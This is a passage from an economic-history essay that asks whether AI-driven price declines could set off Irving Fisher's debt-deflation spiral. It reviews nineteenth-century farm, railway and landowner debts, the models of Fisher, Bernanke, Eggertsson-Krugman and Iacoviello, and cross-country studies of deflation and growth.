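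Mortgage rates in the West did fall. Snowden cites local records from one county in Iowa and one in Nebraska, where the gap with eastern rates narrowed by 2.5 percentage points between 1875 and 1890. But much of the narrowing came from eastern savers sending more money west rather than from expectations about prices.

Short mortgages risked coming due at a bad time. Stock's *Real Estate Mortgages, Foreclosures, and Midwestern Agrarian Unrest, 1865-1920* (1983) notes that a farmer whose loan expired after two bad harvests would generally face foreclosure. Foreclosure was uncommon on average. In Illinois, lenders foreclosed on 0.6 per cent of outstanding mortgages in 1880 and 0.9 per cent in 1888. The rate in Minnesota was 1.4 per cent in 1881 and just under 1.6 per cent in 1891. If each loan lasted four years, between 2 and 6 per cent of mortgages ended in foreclosure.

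In one township in western Kansas, by contrast, 40 of the 88 first mortgages recorded between 1886 and 1888 ended in liquidation. Falling prices alone cannot explain the difference, since Illinois farmers sold in the same markets. Settlers in Kansas, Nebraska and the Dakotas had moved onto dry land that they did not yet know how to farm, and droughts repeatedly destroyed their crops. Stewart, in *The Economics of American Farm Unrest, 1865-1900*, adds that a poor local harvest no longer raised the local price, because buyers could get grain from elsewhere in the world. So farmers could have a small crop and a low price in the same year. Speculation also played some part, because many of the Kansas borrowers were not primarily farmers.

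The losses reached lenders too. By 1890, 187 mortgage companies were raising money in New York and Massachusetts for western farm loans, or had been asked to apply for a licence there. Some sold investors bonds backed by a pool of mortgages. According to *Covered Farm Mortgage Bonds in the Late Nineteenth Century U.S.*, the companies used these bonds to fund loans that were hard to sell individually because of their size, length or risk. The paper reports that the whole system failed in the mortgage crisis of the 1890s.

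### The Populists' complaint

Farmers' anger at creditors, railways and the gold standard produced the People's Party, whose members were known as Populists. In 1896 the party backed the Democratic presidential candidate, William Jennings Bryan. McWilliams (2025) describes the movement as part of a class struggle between the financial elite and working people. Populists complained that low crop prices were ruining them, that monopolist lenders charged too much interest, and that a shortage of money made debts harder to repay.

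The complaint about crop prices looks strongest when measured between certain years. Cotton fell from 11 cents a pound in 1881 to 4.6 cents in 1894, according to W. W. Norton's *The Populist Challenge*, a far steeper drop than the fall in the general price level. But crops were unusually expensive in 1881 and unusually cheap in 1894. Stewart reports that farm prices roughly kept pace with other prices over the whole period after the Civil War, and the available estimates do not show farm incomes falling. Farmers in Iowa and Illinois suffered severe distress in the 1870s, as did those in Kansas and Nebraska in the 1890s, but there was no general farm depression.

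Farmers on the frontier did pay two or three percentage points more interest than those in the Northeast. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen tested the monopoly explanation in 1984 with state figures from the 1890 census. He found that higher default risk in the West and South and legal limits on interest in the Northeast explained nearly all of the difference. Using county data, Snowden also found that, even after allowing for risk, a county that depended entirely on out-of-state money would have paid about 1.5 points more than one that supplied its own. Farmers were right that distance from eastern savings cost them money, but this is not evidence of a monopoly.

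Stock suggests that so many farmers protested, though few lost their farms, because foreclosures among their neighbours made them fear losing their own. If a farmer has 15 neighbours with mortgages and lenders foreclose on 2 per cent of mortgages a year, the chance that at least one neighbour suffers foreclosure within two years is 45 per cent. At a rate of 10 per cent, closer to that in the Kansas township, it is 96 per cent. To test the explanation, Stock ranked twelve midwestern states by the strength of the farmers' movement in the 1880s and compared the ranking with seven measures of mortgage debt. Protest was stronger where debt was more widespread, larger or more variable, even after allowing for farm income. The test supports the explanation but does not settle it, because the sample is small and the measures count mortgages rather than foreclosures.

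Voting figures are consistent with this. In *Populists at the Polls*, Eichengreen, Haines and colleagues (2017) found that Bryan did well in counties where mortgage rates were high and crop prices had fallen most over the previous decade. But crop prices would have had to fall much further for him to win.

Bryan's remedy was free silver, under which the government would coin all the silver people brought to it, at a fixed rate of 16 ounces of silver to one of gold. An ounce of gold was then worth about 30 ounces of silver on the market, so the policy would have created many more dollars and raised prices. Rockoff (1990), in *The "Wizard of Oz" as a Monetary Allegory*, argues that supporters of free silver had a strong case in both theory and evidence.

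Fisher objected that free silver would compensate the wrong people. If debtors lost two-thirds of 1 per cent a year to falling prices, a 10 per cent cut in the dollar's value would make up the loss on a debt fifteen years old. But farm mortgages lasted between four and five years on average, so a typical one was only a little over two years old, and most of the relief would have come at the expense of people who had lent recently. This is a good argument against using inflation to correct past losses, but a weaker one against stopping prices from falling further, and Fisher thought a steadier currency would be a great benefit. After 1896, new gold raised prices without free silver.

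### Railways: too many lines or falling prices?

Railways often borrowed for thirty years or more, much longer than farmers did, so deflation was a greater risk to them. But their failures after the panic of 1873 came too early for deflation to have been the main cause. According to EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025), companies borrowed heavily to build new lines until there were more railway bonds for sale than investors wanted. Many companies went bankrupt, which caused a leading bank to fail. By a common count, 89 of the country's 364 railways failed.

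American prices fell by about 2 per cent a year in the 1870s, so the real burden of a bond issued in 1870 had grown by only about 7 per cent by 1873. A busy railway could have coped with that increase, but a line through country that settlers had not yet reached could not have paid its bondholders even if prices had been stable.

Deflation is more likely to have contributed to the failures of 1893, when prices had been falling for two decades. By mid-1894, companies with about a quarter of all American railway capital were bankrupt and being run by court-appointed receivers. Rail freight charges fell by three-quarters between 1870 and 1900, about twice as much as the general price level fell up to 1896. The extra fall came from lower operating costs and competition between lines.

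At the new price, a railway needed four times as much freight to bring in the same revenue. Busy main lines could manage this, but companies that had built through the same territory had to share the traffic. Most of the debt was also issued partway through the fall in prices, so only part of the fall had increased its burden. Fisher estimated that probably much less than a quarter of American railway bonds in 1896 dated from before 1873. Overbuilding therefore seems to have been the main cause of both waves of failures, with falling prices worsening the second. The trains mostly kept running during bankruptcy, and the reorganised companies emerged with less interest to pay.

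### Landowners and governments that owed gold

Landowners in Britain and Ireland are the closest nineteenth-century parallel to workers whose income AI might take away. Their estates carried mortgages and yearly payments to relatives, often agreed when rents were high. American farmers, railways and steamships then cut the English price of wheat from about 55 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) in the early 1870s to under 23 shillings in 1894. Tenants in the grain-growing counties could not pay the old rents.

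In Ireland, bad harvests and rent strikes added to the pressure. An 1881 act allowed courts to set rents, and the courts commonly cut them by about a fifth, but landlords still owed their lenders the full amount. The technology that made food cheaper had raised output on other people's land. Landowners with few debts became poorer, while heavily indebted ones often had to sell.

Argentina's debts grew heavier for a different reason. Its government and provinces had borrowed in gold, mainly in London, but collected most of their taxes in paper pesos, which the government had stopped exchanging for gold in 1885. Suppose a government collects 100 million paper pesos a year and must pay 20 million gold pesos. When the two are worth the same, the payment takes a fifth of revenue. By 1891 a gold peso cost more than three paper ones, so the same payment would have taken over three-fifths. Prices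 inside Argentina were rising, which would have helped a debtor who owed paper pesos.

The losses nearly brought down Baring Brothers, a London bank that had guaranteed the sale of Argentine bonds but could not find enough buyers. In November 1890 the Bank of England persuaded other banks to help guarantee Barings' debts, and the guarantee fund grew to about £17 million. Argentina fell into a deep slump and stopped paying much of its debt, but the rescue prevented a general run on London's banks.

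### Heavy losses without a lasting spiral

Debt deflation occurs only when debtors' efforts to repay push prices down further, so defaults alone do not amount to it. Contemporaries knew of this danger. Fisher quotes the English economist Alfred Marshall, who wrote that once credit is shaken, everyone tries to exchange goods for money, and "for a long time prices fall because prices have fallen."

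Something like a debt-deflation spiral may well have occurred for a few years after 1873 and again after 1893, when defaults, bank failures and falling prices came together, but it did not continue from one slump to the next. Prices began to rise in 1879, soon after the wave of railway bankruptcies, and steadied again in the late 1880s, although farmers and railways still had large debts. Total money income in the United States also grew over the whole period, although a spiral that long should have reduced it. Many western farmers, railway companies and landowners lost heavily, but the American economy kept producing new income that other debtors could use to repay their loans.

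## Fisher's theory of debt deflation and the models built on it

The fall in prices before 1896 ruined many debtors without setting off a lasting spiral. After the crash of 1929, Fisher worked out how such a spiral could arise. By his own account, he realized only in 1931 that debtors' repayments could themselves push prices down. He published the theory in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933) as a list of 49 short propositions. He called them a "creed" because he stated them without proof, and he was ready to revise them.

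In Fisher's theory, debt deflation occurs only if people and firms owe too much and prices fall soon afterwards. Fisher thought that either condition did limited harm without the other. If heavy debts do not lead to falling prices, the resulting cycle is milder and more regular. If prices fall for some other reason while debts are small, the damage is also much less. Speculation and overconfidence, in his view, matter mainly when they lead people to borrow.

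How much debt is too much depends on income and wealth, and on when payments fall due. As a rough measure, Fisher suggested adding up everything debtors must pay within the year, including interest, instalments, rent and taxes. A loan the lender can call in at any time is more dangerous than one that runs for another twenty years.

Starting from too much debt, Fisher described a chain with nine links:

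1. Debtors or their lenders take fright, and debtors sell goods and assets in a hurry to raise cash.
2. Debtors repay their bank loans, so bank deposits shrink, and the remaining money changes hands more slowly.
3. Prices fall.
4. The net worth of businesses falls even further, and some go bankrupt.
5. Profits fall too.
6. Firms that are making losses cut output and dismiss workers.
7. People become pessimistic.
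8. They hoard money, which slows its circulation again.
9. Interest rates in money fall, but real interest rates rise.

The second link follows from the way banks lend. When a bank makes a loan, it credits the borrower's account with a new deposit. When the borrower repays, the deposit disappears along with the loan. If many borrowers repay at once and few people take out new loans, the quantity of money shrinks, and total spending usually shrinks with it.

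Lower prices then lead to more forced selling. In his 1932 book *Booms and Depressions*, quoted in *Insights on deflation theory*, Fisher explained that the weakest debtors sell first. Their repayments raise the value of the dollar, which increases the real burden of everyone else's debts. Somewhat stronger debtors then get into difficulty and sell too.

### When repayment makes debts heavier

Fisher's central claim was that "the more the debtors pay, the more they owe." This happens in real terms when prices fall by a larger percentage than debts do, because the real value of a debt is the sum owed divided by the price level. Suppose debtors as a group repay 10 per cent of what they owe. If their selling lowers prices by 5 per cent, their real debt falls to 0.90 divided by 0.95, or about 0.95 of what it was. If their selling lowers prices by 15 per cent, their real debt rises to 0.90 divided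 by 0.85, or about 1.06 times what it was.

Fisher compared the economy to a ship, which rights itself after a small tilt but capsizes if it tips too far. He believed that the United States had passed this point after 1929. By March 1933, he estimated, Americans had reduced their debts by about 20 per cent, but the purchasing power of the dollar had risen by about 75 per cent:

0.80 × 1.75 = 1.40

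Real debt had therefore risen by about 40 per cent.

This figure depends heavily on Fisher's choice of wholesale prices, which had fallen by 43 per cent. Consumer prices fell by only about a quarter, which raised the dollar's purchasing power by about a third, so real debt rose by about 7 per cent on that measure. The larger figure is more relevant to a farmer who sold crops at wholesale prices, and the smaller one to a worker who kept the same job at the same pay.

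But the debt burden grew by more than either figure when measured against money income, which fell with output as well as prices. Bernanke (1983), in *Non-Monetary Effects of the Financial Crisis*, cites an estimate that interest and other debt payments rose from 9 per cent of national income in 1929 to 19.8 per cent in 1932–33.

Fisher's arithmetic also does not show that repayment caused the fall in prices. The gold standard was pulling prices down at the same time. *The Macroeconomics of the Great Depression*, a lecture Bernanke gave in 1994, compares up to 26 countries and shows that between 1931 and 1935 wholesale price inflation was about 9 percentage points a year lower in those still on gold than in those that had left it. The countries that left gold also recovered faster. This weakens the case that debtors' selling was the main cause of the deflation, but it supports Fisher's remedy.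 He wanted governments to raise prices back to the average level at which existing debtors had borrowed, and then hold them there. He pointed out that Sweden had kept its price level within 2 per cent of a chosen target for almost two years.

### What inventions do in Fisher's theory

In Fisher's theory, new inventions play their part before prices start to fall, by encouraging people to borrow too much. Fisher thought that people most often do so because they see a chance of unusual profit, for example from an invention, a new industry or newly opened land. An investor who expects to make 100 per cent a year with money borrowed at 6 per cent has a strong incentive to keep borrowing. Fisher traced the debts behind the crisis of 1837 partly to canals and steamboats, those behind the crisis of 1873 to railways and western farms, and many of those of 1929 to inventions and technical improvements.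 He added that such debts usually grow bigger and faster than debts caused by misfortune.

A boom in borrowing to build AI would fit this part of the theory well. But the fall in prices that Fisher described comes from forced selling and shrinking bank money, which reduce total spending, rather than from cheaper production. In growth deflation, total spending need not shrink. McWilliams's argument starts with growth deflation and ends with the defaults and bank failures of Fisher's theory, so some further event would have to connect the two.

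Fisher wrote in a footnote that the gold standard could not have held prices at their 1929 level indefinitely, partly because the volume of trade was increasing and gold might not keep up. But he rejected the popular idea that overproduction causes depressions, saying that people who believed it were "mistaking too little money for too much goods." He also listed unemployment caused by technology as a separate problem, which would remain even if the price level were perfectly stable.

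### Why a transfer from debtors to creditors can reduce spending

An obvious objection to Fisher's theory is that every debt is somebody's asset. When prices fall, the lender gains as much purchasing power as the borrower loses, so the country as a whole is no poorer. Bernanke says in his lecture that this objection limited the theory's influence among academic economists.

The American economist James Tobin replied that debtors and creditors have different spending habits. Iacoviello's *House Prices, Borrowing Constraints, and Monetary Policy in the Business Cycle* (2005) opens with Tobin's description of typical debtors. Many are young families who buy and furnish a home before they have earned enough to pay for it. Others are business owners who want more buildings and machines than they can buy with their own money. Such debtors usually face borrowing limits, so they spend much of any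 extra money they get and cut back sharply when they lose money.

Suppose a country's debts equal its yearly income of $100 billion, and prices unexpectedly fall by 2 per cent. About $2 billion of purchasing power passes from debtors to creditors. If debtors cut their spending by 40 cents for each dollar they lose, and creditors spend 10 cents more for each dollar they gain, total spending falls by about $0.6 billion. Firms sell less, and some cut their prices again.

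The size of this effect depends on the gap between 40 cents and 10, and sceptics doubted that the real gap was large enough to matter. Mervyn King, later governor of the Bank of England, suggested in 1994 that it might be, because debtors who have just suffered a loss save more as a precaution against another, and creditors do not increase their spending enough to make up for it.

Falling prices also affect spending through money and expectations. Cash buys more when prices are lower, which encourages people who hold it to spend, but buyers who expect prices to keep falling may wait. *Irving Fisher's debt deflation analysis* (2013) uses Tobin's 1975 model to separate the effect of a lower price level from the effect of a continuing fall. In the model, the economy recovers or spirals downwards depending on which forces are stronger. *Insights on deflation theory* objects that the model takes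 their strength as given and so doesn't explain why a spiral would occur. This criticism is fair. Tobin's model answers the claim that Fisher's spiral is impossible, but it gives little indication of how likely one is.

### How defaults cut off lending

Bernanke replied in 1983 that part of what borrowers lose goes to nobody, so his argument does not rely on spending habits. A bank that lends to a household or small firm has to work out whether it will be repaid. Collateral, such as a house or farm that the bank can seize, makes this much cheaper, because the bank is fairly safe even if it has misjudged the borrower.

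When prices and incomes fall, the collateral shrinks relative to the debt. The bank could investigate and supervise each borrower more closely, which is expensive, or charge more interest, which makes default more likely. In practice it often refuses the loan, so even borrowers with sound plans lose access to credit and buy less. Bank failures reduce lending further, because a bank's knowledge of its customers is hard to replace, and surviving banks that fear a run would rather hold assets they can sell quickly than make new loans.

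This distress was widespread in the early 1930s. At the start of 1933, the owners of 45 per cent of American farms were behind on their payments. A year later, 62 per cent of mortgaged owner-occupied homes in Cleveland were in default. By the end of 1933 there were about half as many banks as in 1929. The gap between the interest rates on riskier company bonds and on government bonds widened from 2.5 percentage points in 1929–30 to nearly 8 in mid-1932, so low rates on safe bonds gave a misleading impression of easy money. Small firms suffered most. In 1932, companies with assets of $50,000 or less lost a third of their capital, while companies with more than $50 million stayed profitable as a group throughout the period.

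The deflation of 1921–22 supports Fisher's view that debt and falling prices do most damage together. Prices dropped sharply then too, but no mass insolvency followed. Bernanke attributes the difference partly to the greater fall in prices after 1929 and partly to the borrowing between the two deflations. Urban mortgage debt, for example, grew from $11 billion in 1920 to $27 billion in 1929.

Bernanke also tested the theory with monthly US data from the interwar years. Unexpected changes in money or prices accounted for no more than half of the fall in output between mid-1930 and March 1933. His estimates explained changes in output noticeably better when he added the deposits of failing banks and the debts of failing firms. By 1994, however, he accepted that this evidence was not conclusive, because the failures may simply have coincided with whatever else deepened the slump in 1931 and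 1932.

The international comparison is stronger evidence, at least about banks. After allowing for whether a country was on the gold standard, a year of banking panic reduced the growth of manufacturing output by about 9 percentage points. Bernanke argues that whether a country had a panic depended mainly on its banking system and policies, rather than on whether its economy was already weaker. But there was too little data on debt to test the effect of insolvent borrowers in the same way.

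### When interest rates cannot fall far enough

A central bank can normally make up for debtors' lost spending by cutting interest rates, which encourages other people to spend. Eggertsson and Krugman (2012), in *Debt, Deleveraging, and the Liquidity Trap*, examine what happens when rates reach the lower bound. Their simplest model has two groups with equal incomes. Impatient borrowers owe as much as lenders allow, and patient savers lend to them. Lenders suddenly reduce the limit, perhaps because they realise that they had overvalued the assets behind the loans. The process then runs as follows:

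1. Borrowers must repay quickly, so they cut their spending.
2. Savers must spend more if the economy is to sell everything it produces.
3. Savers will do so only if the real interest rate falls.
4. If the rate has to fall below zero, the central bank cannot cut far enough, and prices fall.
5. If debts are fixed in money, lower prices make them heavier, and borrowers must cut their spending again.

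The real interest rate at which savers fill the gap is given by:

1 + real interest rate = (income + new debt limit) ÷ (β × (income + old debt))

Income means one group's yearly income, and β, a number just below 1, measures how patient savers are. The table shows the results of the model's equations for a hypothetical case in which each group earns 100 a year, borrowers initially owe 100 and β is 0.96.

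| New debt limit | 100 | 95 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate needed | 4.2% | 1.6% | −1.0% |
| Fall in prices if debts adjust with the price level | none | none | 1.0% |
| Fall in prices if debts are fixed in money | none | none | 2.1% |

When lenders cut the limit to 95, the central bank can keep prices steady by lowering the interest rate to 1.6 per cent. When they cut it to 90, the rate would have to be negative to do the same. With the central bank's rate at zero, prices have to fall at once so that people expect them to rise again later. That expected inflation makes the real interest rate negative.

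In the last row of the table, which includes Fisher's spiral, nominal debt roughly doubles the fall in prices, from 1.0 to 2.1 per cent. The equations imply that the spiral multiplies the fall by one plus the borrowers' debt ratio, so it would triple the fall if borrowers owed two years' income. In this model the spiral comes to a stop, with each further fall in prices smaller than the one before, whereas Fisher feared it would continue until almost everyone was bankrupt.

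Eggertsson and Krugman then add production to the model, with some prices that adjust slowly. Output now falls along with prices, and a rise in productivity can make the slump worse, a result they call the paradox of toil. Normally, cheaper production lowers prices and raises output. At the lower bound, lower prices increase the real burden of debt, so borrowers spend less, and savers have no reason to spend more because the interest rate has not changed.

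Of the results from these models, the paradox of toil comes closest to McWilliams's argument, because in it cheaper production reduces output through its effect on debtors. But this happens only if lenders have already cut borrowers' credit so severely that the central bank cannot lower interest rates any further. The result also assumes that higher productivity has no direct effect on spending, which Eggertsson and Krugman acknowledge is a simplification. People who expect AI to raise their incomes for years might start spending more immediately.

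Eggertsson and Krugman's model also partly answers another criticism in *Insights on deflation theory*, that none of Tobin, King and Bernanke explains why a slump would last when unemployment should push wages down until firms hire again. In the model, faster cuts in wages and prices deepen the slump because they increase the real burden of debt while interest rates remain at zero. The slump lasts until borrowers have reduced their debts to the new limit. Government borrowing can support spending in the meantime.

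### Why nominal debt weakens a productivity boom

When interest rates are above their lower bound, the effect of nominal debt depends on why prices are changing. In Iacoviello's model of the American economy, patient households lend, while other households and business owners borrow against property. The debts are fixed in dollars, and borrowers spend more of any extra dollar than lenders do.

When demand weakens, output and prices fall together. Lower prices raise the real value of debts, so borrowers cut their spending and output falls further. Iacoviello measured this by simulating a surprise rise in interest rates in a basic version of the model and adding up the lost output over 40 quarters. The loss was 3.33 per cent with only the usual effect of interest rates, and 3.82 per cent when falling property prices also limited borrowing. When debts were also fixed in money terms, debt deflation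 increased the loss by about a sixth, to 4.42 per cent.

Nominal debt dampens the effect of supply shocks on output, because these shocks move prices and output in opposite directions. If costs rise unexpectedly, output falls but prices rise. The higher prices reduce the real value of debts, so borrowers cut their spending by less than they otherwise would. If productivity improves, output rises but prices fall. The real value of debts then increases, so borrowers raise their spending by less.

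In the example of the country with debts of $100 billion, suppose AI adds $5 billion to real income, people spend all of it, and prices unexpectedly fall by 2 per cent. The transfer from debtors to creditors reduces spending by $0.6 billion, so spending rises by $4.4 billion instead of $5 billion. The transfer would have to be more than eight times as large to cancel the whole gain.

In Iacoviello's model, likewise, output still rises after a productivity gain, but by less than it would if debts adjusted with the price level. Output also falls further short of what the economy could now produce, which could leave some people out of work.

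American data for 1974 to 2003 partly support the model. In those data, output responds slowly to a surprise rise in inflation, and the model reproduces this pattern much better with nominal debts than without them. But a formal statistical test rejects the model as a full description of the data.

More importantly for AI, the model leaves out much of what made the 1930s so bad. Borrowers never default, banks never fail and the central bank can always cut interest rates. Iacoviello also designed the model for small disturbances, and its productivity gains fade almost at once, whereas those from AI could be large and lasting. Finally, borrowers in the model share in the gain, because households at their credit limit receive 36 per cent of all wages and their pay rises broadly in line with output. If AI raised output while cutting the pay of indebted workers, they would repay heavier debts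 from smaller incomes, and the model's reassuring result would no longer apply to them.

### What would turn growth deflation into Fisher's spiral

Cheaper production does not by itself force debtors to sell, as long as total spending holds up. Fisher's chain would start only if many debtors could no longer pay or if lenders would no longer renew their loans.

AI could cause debt deflation by reducing the incomes of indebted workers, or by earning less than expected for investors who had borrowed to build it. Companies that expected a return of 100 per cent and earned 3 per cent would struggle to repay loans at 6 per cent, whatever happened to the price level. The danger would be greater if many of these debts fell due soon, because borrowers with long loans have time to adjust. It would also be greater if interest rates had been set without allowing for the fall in prices.

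Defaults would then have to reduce spending across the economy. This could happen if they damaged banks so badly that the banks stopped lending to sound borrowers, or if debtors everywhere cut back at once and creditors did not spend more to make up the difference. Prices would then fall because of weak demand as well as lower production costs, and nominal debt would deepen the downturn instead of only weakening a boom.

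Even then, debt deflation would follow only if the central bank failed to stop it. Hyman Minsky, an American economist who extended Fisher's theory, argued in 1981 that modern central banks had prevented such spirals by refinancing debtors and lenders in trouble, but that this had led to inflation alongside a stagnant economy. At the lower bound, a central bank can still promise higher future inflation, which would reduce the real interest rate today. Eggertsson and Krugman point out that the promise works only if people believe it, and central bankers are better known for fighting inflation than for creating it.

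## Statistics from many countries: does deflation hurt, and does debt make it worse?

If Fisher was right, falling prices should do the most harm where people owe the most. Economists have tested this by comparing growth in years of rising and falling prices across many countries. The best-known studies find little harm outside the 1930s, but two replies argue that these studies understate the harm because of the choice and quality of their price data.

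### Deflation and depression outside the 1930s

In *Deflation and Depression*, Kehoe and Atkeson (2004) studied 17 countries with more than a century of data. They split each country's history into five-year periods and compared average inflation with average growth. They counted a period as a deflation if prices fell on average, and as a depression if output fell on average.

Deflation and depression coincided most often in 1929–34, when all 16 countries with data had deflation and 8 had a depression. In the other periods, 65 of 73 deflations came without a depression and 21 of 29 depressions came without deflation, according to Mises Daily's *Deflation and Depression*. Even in the early 1930s, an extra percentage point of deflation was associated with only 0.4 percentage points less growth a year, and this could be due to chance. In the other periods, it was associated with 0.04 points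 less growth.

This method sets a high bar for harm, because a country whose growth drops from 3 per cent to 1 per cent does not count as having a depression. Five-year periods also hide short slumps. The period 1919–24 includes both the American collapse after the First World War and the recovery that followed. *Deflation and Monetary Policy in a Historical Perspective* (Bordo and Filardo, 2004) puts the fall in output during that collapse at 18 per cent.

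The relationship between inflation and growth may also not be a straight line. Dorval and Smith (2013), in *Interwar Inflation, Unexpected Inflation, and Output Growth*, describe a later study of the same countries by Benhabib and Spiegel, which allowed for a curve. Growth rose with inflation up to a moderate rate. Above that rate, growth fell as inflation rose, or showed no clear link to it. Fitting one straight line to all the data makes deflation look harmless, because very high inflation goes with slow growth too.

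Dorval and Smith studied up to 26 countries between the world wars and compared each country's growth with its own average. Growth was clearly slower when inflation was lower. The loss of output associated with a fall in wholesale prices was larger than the gain associated with an equal rise.

Dorval and Smith also checked whether unexpected deflation did more damage than expected deflation. It should if deflation does harm by making debts heavier, because lenders and borrowers can allow for a fall in prices that they foresee. Dorval and Smith found little sign of this, which is some evidence against Fisher's theory. But they estimated expectations from past prices alone, which are a rough guide to what borrowers believed in 1930.

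Bordo and Filardo used records from 30 countries over two centuries. They classed deflations as good if output grew, bad if there was a recession, and "ugly" if there was a severe recession and prices fell steeply. Since they sorted mainly by lost output, the number of good deflations depends partly on the cutoffs they chose. Their test of whether earlier banking crises mattered is more informative. A deflation had a 93 per cent chance of being good if the country had no banking crisis in the five years before prices peaked, but only a 38 per cent chance if it did. The estimate rests on few episodes, but it fits Bernanke's argument that damaged banks turn a fall in prices into a slump.

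Bordo and Filardo also tested whether deflation reinforced itself. Before 1913, on average, only about 5 per cent of one year's deflation carried over into the next, compared with 15 per cent of inflation. This is evidence against a deflationary spiral in those years. But the gold standard pulled each country's prices back towards the world level, so prices might behave differently without it.

### Falling property prices and private debt

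*The costs of deflations* (Borio, Erdem and colleagues, 2015) added debts and asset prices to the comparison, using data for up to 38 economies from 1870 to 2013. Output per person grew on average by 1.5 per cent in years when consumer prices fell and 2.7 per cent in years when they rose. Most of this gap comes from the years between the two world wars. Before 1914, growth was almost the same whether prices rose or fell, and after the Second World War it was slightly faster in deflation years, at 3.2 per cent compared with 2.7 per cent.

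They then looked at lasting deflations, in which consumer prices stayed below their peak for at least five years, and compared growth before and after the peak. They did the same for peaks in share and property prices. Total growth over five years was about 10 percentage points lower after a property price peak than before it, and the slowdown after a share price peak was similar. Once they allowed for share and property price peaks, a peak in consumer prices made no significant difference to growth over five years, even between the world wars.

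To test Fisher's theory, Borio and colleagues asked whether growth slowed more after a price peak when debts were larger. They found no such effect for consumer prices, with either public or private debt. They did find one for property prices, but only when they measured private debt by the credit gap, which is how far a country's ratio of private credit to GDP is from its long-run trend. They estimated that a ratio 10 points above trend would deepen the slowdown after a property price peak from about 8 percentage points to nearly 11.

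They suggest that asset prices matter more than consumer prices because the losses are larger. In the 2008 crisis, American housing lost about $9.1 trillion in value and shares lost about $11.3 trillion. If consumer prices had fallen by 1 per cent a year for three years, the real value of American debts would have risen by only about $1.1 trillion, and lenders would have gained what borrowers lost.

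This comparison assumes mild deflation. Between 1929 and 1933, consumer prices fell by about 18 per cent in the typical country in the sample. A fall of that size would have added roughly $8 trillion to the real value of the same American debts, which is close to the loss on housing.

The test of debt's effect is also weak, and Borio and colleagues call it exploratory. After they excluded growth figures affected by the world wars, they had only five consumer price peaks from the interwar years, the period that inspired Fisher's theory. They count only four lasting deflations since 1945. Most of the other peaks date from before 1914, when the private debt records cover only bank loans. Debt could easily have an effect that doesn't show up in such data.

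### Consumer prices or producer prices?

Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2016), in *Deflation in Asia*, repeated much of this analysis with producer prices, which are the prices farms and factories receive for their goods (called wholesale prices in older records). Wholesale price indices for the nineteenth century were compiled at the time, while most consumer price indices for that period were compiled later. Producer prices also fall more often, which gives more cases to study. Eichengreen, Park and Shin count 29 lasting deflations in producer prices since the Second World War, but only 5 in consumer prices.

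The table shows their figures for average yearly growth in output per person. Low inflation means less than 10 per cent.

| | 1870–1913 | 1920–38 | 1947–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low inflation in consumer prices | 1.6% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Falling consumer prices | 1.2% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Low inflation in producer prices | 1.9% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Falling producer prices | 1.3% | 0.4% | 2.1% |

Since the Second World War, growth has been about 0.7 percentage points slower in years of falling producer prices, and this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap for consumer prices is only 0.3 points and could be due to chance. But it widens to between 1.3 and 1.8 points if the comparison starts in 1950 and allows for poorer countries growing faster as they catch up. The late 1940s distort the average because prices swung sharply while countries were repairing war damage and lifting controls.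 The link with producer prices remains when Eichengreen and colleagues allow for falling share and property prices.

Their results on debt are mixed. After a peak in producer prices, growth slowed more in countries where private debt was high relative to GDP. This supports Fisher, but the effect is small. A debt ratio 10 points above trend would reduce growth by about 0.8 percentage points in total over five years. The effect disappears when they use the credit gap instead, and their results for public debt point in opposite directions for consumer and producer prices.

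Producer prices are an imperfect test of whether deflation causes harm. They include many raw materials, which get cheaper when world demand weakens, so falling prices may be a result of a recession rather than its cause. Many of the indices also cover only manufactured goods or commodities, while much of the work that AI could make cheaper is in services.

### How errors in old price records hide the harm

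Kaufmann (2020), in *Is Deflation Costly After All?*, argues that nineteenth-century deflations look harmless partly because the price records put some years in the wrong group. Suppose industrial output really grows by 7 per cent in years of rising prices and 1 per cent in years of falling prices, a gap of 6 points. Now suppose that a fifth of the years in each group belong in the other:

- Recorded growth in deflation years is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.2 per cent.
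- Recorded growth in inflation years is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 per cent.

The measured gap is then only 3.6 points. In general:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of recorded deflation years that are wrong − share of recorded inflation years that are wrong)

Random errors of this kind always shrink the gap. They do not cancel out over a larger number of years.

A second error arises because statisticians often calculate real output by dividing its money value by a price index. Suppose money output grows by 3 per cent and prices rise by 1 per cent, so real output grows by 2 per cent. If a faulty index shows prices falling by 2 per cent, the same error makes the year look like a deflation with 5 per cent growth. Such errors can even make growth look faster when prices fall. The records of Switzerland, Spain, Portugal and Finland show this pattern, and Kaufmann suspects that poor price data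 explain it but regards the evidence as only suggestive.

Kaufmann used an index of American industrial production from 1800 to 1899 that measures physical quantities, to avoid the second error. He also compared a standard consumer price index with a new one built from wholesale prices to reduce the first error, since a mistake is less likely if both show a fall. The two indexes differed on whether prices had risen or fallen in 29 of the 100 years.

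Both indices can still be wrong in the same year because they share some defects, such as the lack of prices for services. To find out how often this happens, Kaufmann built similar indices from data for 1960–2017, when the true inflation rate is known. Both put inflation on the wrong side of its average at the same time in 11 per cent of the years when it was below average and 20 per cent of the years when it was above. He therefore assumed a joint error rate of 15 per cent for the nineteenth century.

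| | One price index | Two indices, unrelated errors | Two indices, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial growth when prices rose | 6.5% | 7.8% | 9.7% |
| US industrial growth when prices fell | 4.5% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Shortfall in percentage points | 2.1 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| Extra UK unemployment when prices fell, in percentage points | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

The shortfall of 2.1 points in the first column could be due to chance, but those of 4.5 and 7.6 points are statistically significant. British figures for 1830–99, which are probably more reliable, show the same pattern. The American result also holds when Kaufmann allows for bank panics, falling share prices and slow growth in the money supply.

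Kaufmann makes a strong case that earlier studies understated the link between deflation and slow growth. The size of the correction is less certain because the largest estimate depends on the assumed rate of shared errors. In every version, American industry kept growing in deflation years, so the harm he finds is slower growth rather than a depression. His study does not test the effect of debt or separate deflation caused by cheaper production from deflation caused by weak demand.

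### Japan: a long deflation with heavy debts

Japan's deflation began after share and land prices had collapsed in the early 1990s and left its banks with heavy losses. According to Borio and colleagues, consumer prices fell by only 4 per cent in total between 1998 and 2012. Japan's GDP in yen fell more, by about 8 per cent between 1997 and 2012, so a debt that stayed the same in yen grew by almost 9 per cent relative to the country's income.

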